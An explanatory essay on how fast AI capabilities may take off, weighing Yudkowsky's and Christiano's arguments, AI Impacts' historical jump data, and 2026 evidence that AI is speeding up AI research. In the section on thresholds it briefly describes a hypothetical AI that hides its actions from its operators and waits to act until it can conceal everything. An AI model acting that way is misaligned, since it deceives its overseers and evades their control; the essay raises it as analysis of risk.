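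A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them better at accumulating culture* accepts that such changes probably existed and raises the question of whether human designers would miss them. AI companies search far more deliberately than evolution did, but they still miss things for a while. Reasoning models, for example, rest on a fairly simple idea, yet companies released none until 2024. The steeper trend that followed is a milder version of what Yudkowsky has in mind.

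A variant of the argument is that if a larger brain explains most of the difference between humans and other apes, more computing power might bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts answers that if more hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they came near AGI, which is roughly what has happened.

### A single simple algorithm

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, somebody might find it in a single step. AI Impacts lists a few reasons to suspect that it does, including that intelligence evolved relatively quickly and that the mental moves needed for Go may be nearly all that many other tasks require. It replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps are still rare.

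Software can improve abruptly. A crude method of sorting a list compares every item with every other, which takes about a trillion steps for a million items. A good method takes about 20 million steps, so it is about 50,000 times as fast. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a reader suggested that a discovery of this kind could set off a fast takeoff. Christiano asked for a past example with significant economic impact, and said that even one would change his view a bit. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field, and thought such leaps mostly happened on problems that few people work on.

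The argument also changes if developers already have the algorithm, because they would then mainly need more hardware and some adjustments, which they can add gradually. AI Impacts suggested in 2018 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might already be the simple idea. The record since then fits that possibility better than the alternative, since time horizons have risen from minutes to more than a day without an obvious switch to a different kind of system.

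In 2021 Yudkowsky described the generality of GPT-3 as weirdly shallow, and expected researchers to find a deeper kind eventually. That may still happen, but a system with deeper generality would now have to compete with models much more capable than GPT-3.

### Thresholds of usefulness

AI might become useful or dangerous suddenly even if its abilities improve steadily, just as boats can improve for years before one first reaches the next island. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that wants to act without its operators noticing. It has good reason to wait while it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, but it can act once it can conceal everything, so a gradual improvement in concealment could lead to an abrupt change in behaviour.

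In 2018 AI Impacts replied that it knew of few large jumps in technical performance or value, and that the argument did not explain why AI should be especially prone to them. The first part of this reply no longer holds up well. Distance thresholds probably explain three of the ten largest historical jumps, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

The Atlantic cases also suggest that crossing a threshold causes a large jump when the new technology is already far ahead in some other respect, as aeroplanes were in speed. AI is already much faster than people at many tasks and easy to copy, but it is often too unreliable to work alone. Becoming reliable enough could cause a similar jump for AI, as gaining enough range to cross the Atlantic did for aeroplanes.

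Whether it does depends on how well people can make up for the AI's shortcomings. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and an AI can do it in one hour but leaves mistakes that take a person 20 hours to find and fix. The job now takes 21 hours, so it goes about twice as fast. It goes nearly seven times as fast if the repairs shrink to five hours, and 20 times as fast if they shrink to one. Once the AI needs no help, the job goes 40 times as fast. Most of the gain comes before full automation, as Christiano expected. But if people can't fix the mistakes and have to do the whole job themselves until the AI is reliable, the 40-fold gain arrives at once.

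AI Impacts gives driving as an example of both situations. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. But human drivers can't acquire a computer's speed, so some of the improvement may not come until cars can drive themselves.

### Competition with people

Matching humans could itself be a threshold, because an AI slightly worse than the available workers may earn little, while one slightly better may replace them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. Go programs took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

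Chess is a counterexample, since computers took about fifty years to go from weak human play to the top. Go programs also took decades, measured from the level of a weak amateur. Their progress looks faster because the Go comparison covers only professionals. Christiano notes that professional Go ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, so a program can pass all of them with a fairly modest gain.

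AI Impacts adds that people differ in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, which has been true so far. So there is no single day when AI becomes competitive with humans, though there could be one for a particular occupation.

### A first version that starts high

Some properties of a new invention are impressive from the start. The first aeroplane did not go far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to start with microscopic flying machines and work up to that size. The first AGI might similarly start at a high level on something that matters.

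AI Impacts gives its usual reply that an important novelty should show up in some older and broader metric. It also points out that humans have general intelligence, but a limited form of it. People reached human-level intelligence and did not immediately go far beyond it. So a general mind does not have to be superhuman, although one that runs on computers may be easier to improve than one that runs on a brain.

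A related argument is that once developers have one AGI, they can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that each copy would usually replace a slightly worse program already running on the same machine. Copying can therefore multiply the effect of a jump but can't create one. This seems right if the previous generation was nearly as good. But if a threshold separates the two generations, copying makes the threshold matter much more.

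### Do investors smooth out the gains?

AI Impacts also makes a general argument against jumps in the things people value most. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, and today's bullets reach only 100. Manufacturers would then spend far more to reach 500, up to the point where the new gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the higher cost would offset most of the gain.

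The historical evidence for this is mixed, as it is for the broader idea that effort smooths progress. The atomic bomb seems to fit both ideas, but high-temperature superconductors fit neither, since investors can't pay for a discovery when nobody knows where to look for it.

Go fits the argument well. Before DeepMind began working on Go, small teams or single programmers wrote the best programs. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he lowered his estimate to about ten years. DeepMind built that lead over several versions, but it is still the largest in AI's record, and it came when a rich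 company entered a field that had attracted little money. Large language models now attract enormous investment, and their leads over the trend have usually been a few months at most.

Christiano accordingly makes an exception for sudden changes in spending. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history and then spent a trillion dollars in a single year.

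Yudkowsky's main objection is that investors are not nearly so far-sighted. If they were, he argues, somebody would have built factories for mRNA vaccines before Covid-19, since the profits would obviously have been large. He thinks major advances often come from people who know something the rest of the field has missed, as the Wright brothers did. Investors may narrowly miss the approach that leads to AGI.

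Another weakness of the argument is that it only concerns value after costs. The hundredfold gun would still threaten an opposing army even if it cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. Whether somebody could gain a dangerous lead depends more on the new system's power than on its value for money.

### Can one choose a reference class to suit the conclusion?

In the 2021 dialogues, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and asked others to prove an exception. He thought this default came from competitive manufacturing industries, in which many small improvements add up to a gain of perhaps 10% a year. In his view, one could just as well start from the Wright Flyer, the atomic bomb, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought his own list was much broader. It included computers, semiconductors,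 aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He said Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would resemble nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky and Christiano could both claim the aeroplane as support because they were asking different questions about it. Yudkowsky focused on the fact that it flew when its predecessors had not, while Christiano focused on how much further work it needed before it mattered to anybody.

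Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued that the base rate hardly matters once we know what kind of thing AI is, just as someone in a bookshop needn't worry that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so Bensinger would estimate its effects from what human intelligence can do rather than from how often inventions such as telescopes or steam engines transformed the world on arrival.

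Rohin Shah, who assumed a base rate of 5%, replied that he would abandon it if he learned that AGI depended on something as new as nuclear physics was to bomb-makers, but he saw no sign of that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that a good understanding of the mechanism would be more useful than any base rate. In 1940 a physicist could learn much more about bombs from the energy in uranium than from the history of gunpowder. But nobody has a comparable calculation for intelligence, and it is even easier to pick a reference class for its conclusion when it contains only humans than when it contains 38 trends. The charge of bias towards smoothness also fits AI Impacts' collection poorly, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed to jump.

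A better test is who predicted the following years more accurately. Christiano said in 2021 that people would have bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and that these would speed up programming a lot before anything more dramatic happened. He also expected AI companies to attract investment on the scale of trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled out. By May 2026, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and in November the company sought a stock market valuation of $1.4 trillion.

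So Christiano has better predicted the progress of AI before AGI. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who said at the time that he would not be surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. His confident predictions are about what happens after AI passes some critical level. Because his view allows nearly anything before then, events so far don't support it either.

### How lumpy is innovation?

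The economist Robin Hanson had debated much the same question with Yudkowsky in 2008, in a series of blog posts later collected in a book. Hanson's main claim was that innovation is not very lumpy, meaning that most progress comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. If so, one team would find it hard to get far ahead of everyone else.

The lumpier progress is, the larger the lead a team can gain by keeping one discovery secret. If a year's progress consists of 100 equal improvements, keeping one secret gives a team a lead of less than four days. If a single discovery provides half of the year's progress, keeping it secret gives the team a six-month lead. Hanson later pointed out that scientific citations are concentrated on a few papers to about the same degree across fields, and he saw no reason to think that AI research was much lumpier than other research. But citations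 are only a rough measure of importance, and we can learn little from them about discoveries that companies keep secret.

Some of Hanson's more specific predictions have done worse. He expected useful AI to consist of many specialised parts, and Yudkowsky saw GPT-3's wide range of abilities as a refutation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. But AI can become more general without large jumps in progress. Models have become far more general than Hanson expected, while the gaps between successive models have stayed about as small as he would have predicted.

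### AI that helps to build AI

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two ideas that people often discuss together: sudden emergence, in which AGI itself arrives abruptly, and an explosive aftermath, in which AI changes abruptly once AGI exists. Neither implies the other. The argument from history has so far been almost entirely about sudden emergence, whereas an explosive aftermath depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own development.

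In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2018 AI Impacts replied that positive feedback is common and very rarely goes fast enough or far enough to dominate the world, but said it might change its view if there were quantitative evidence of an unusually strong feedback loop.

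Yudkowsky expects the loop of AI improving AI to have a sharp threshold, like a nuclear reactor. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grow to about 22 billion if each is 1.001 times the size of the last. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it.

The pile is a misleading guide to how fast an AI loop would grow. If each generation is 1.001 times as large as the last, doubling takes 693 generations. A pile gets through these quickly because a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if an AI generation takes three months, 693 of them would take more than 170 years. An AI loop that only just passed its threshold would be hardly noticeable next to the progress human researchers were already making. To be explosive, it would have to pass the threshold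 by a wide margin or have very short generations.

By 2026 there was some evidence to replace these analogies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, describes how AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. That month METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If we simply divide the extra progress in that proportion, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI.

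Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the speed-up from increasing. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said it might meet this threshold very soon. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

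Salvaggio is more sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic had redacted evidence, had commissioned the METR report and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure. The faster trend also appears in models that anyone can test, but it can't show on its own how much of the speed-up AI caused.

AI's contribution to the research itself may be much larger than twofold. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress also needs computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly supply. A simple formula shows the effect:

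**pace of progress = (research work)^a × (computing power)^(1 − a)**

Here a is the weight of research work. If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times as much research work when a is one half, and eight times as much when a is one third. These weights are only illustrations. The formula also makes further acceleration harder, since the next doubling would need another fourfold or eightfold increase in research work.

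Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give another reason to expect a slower loop in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. People remain the bottleneck if AI can run experiments but not choose good ones.

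Both findings can be true, because AI can help a great deal with research that it could not do alone. AI Impacts' 2018 reply now looks too dismissive, as there is decent evidence of a feedback loop strong enough to change the pace at a leading company. It is much less clear whether the loop will keep getting stronger. A single doubling of the pace might be the start of an explosion, or a one-off gain from giving every researcher a set of fast assistants. Chip designers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet hardware improved at a fairly steady rate throughout.

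### A fast takeoff without a jump

Whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends on a race between two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement takes more work than the last, as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose we measure progress in doublings of ability:

**time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (increase in work needed ÷ increase in research speed)**

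If doubling ability makes research twice as fast and the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much work, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took a year.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 2 years |
| 0.8 times as long | 4.5 years |
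| the same time | 10 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 26 years |

The first row is close to a sequence that Christiano described in 2021, in which AI research doubles its pace, then doubles it again after six months and again after three. It contains no discontinuity, because no doubling arrives more than six months ahead of the previous pace. The second takes six months instead of twelve, and the third takes three instead of six. After all ten doublings, AI is about eight years ahead of where the original pace would have put it.

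The rarity of jumps is therefore fairly weak evidence about the speed of takeoff. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy also assumes no jump, yet its median takeoff takes three years. Davidson's best guess is that going from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. To grow 10,000-fold in three years, effective compute must double every 2.7 months on average.

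Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree less than it first appears, since both expect progress to be extremely fast by the time AI matches people at everything. They disagree about whether the world will already have changed a lot by then. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its normal rate until AI was strong enough to ignore human institutions, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from having much effect.

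Kapoor and colleagues agree with him about the obstacles but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace at which AI transforms society, however fast its abilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Their argument is plausible for hospitals and law firms but less convincing for AI research, where a company can use a new model the day it finishes training, without anyone else's approval.

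*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Recent evidence supports the claim that AI is beginning to speed up its own development. It does not yet show whether each doubling will take half as long as the last or slightly longer, and the table's results range from two to 26 years depending on which is true. AISI warns that AI could progress faster than people can measure what it can do and develop and test safeguards. They would have much less time for that work if each doubling took half as long as the last, even if every new model were only modestly better than the one before.
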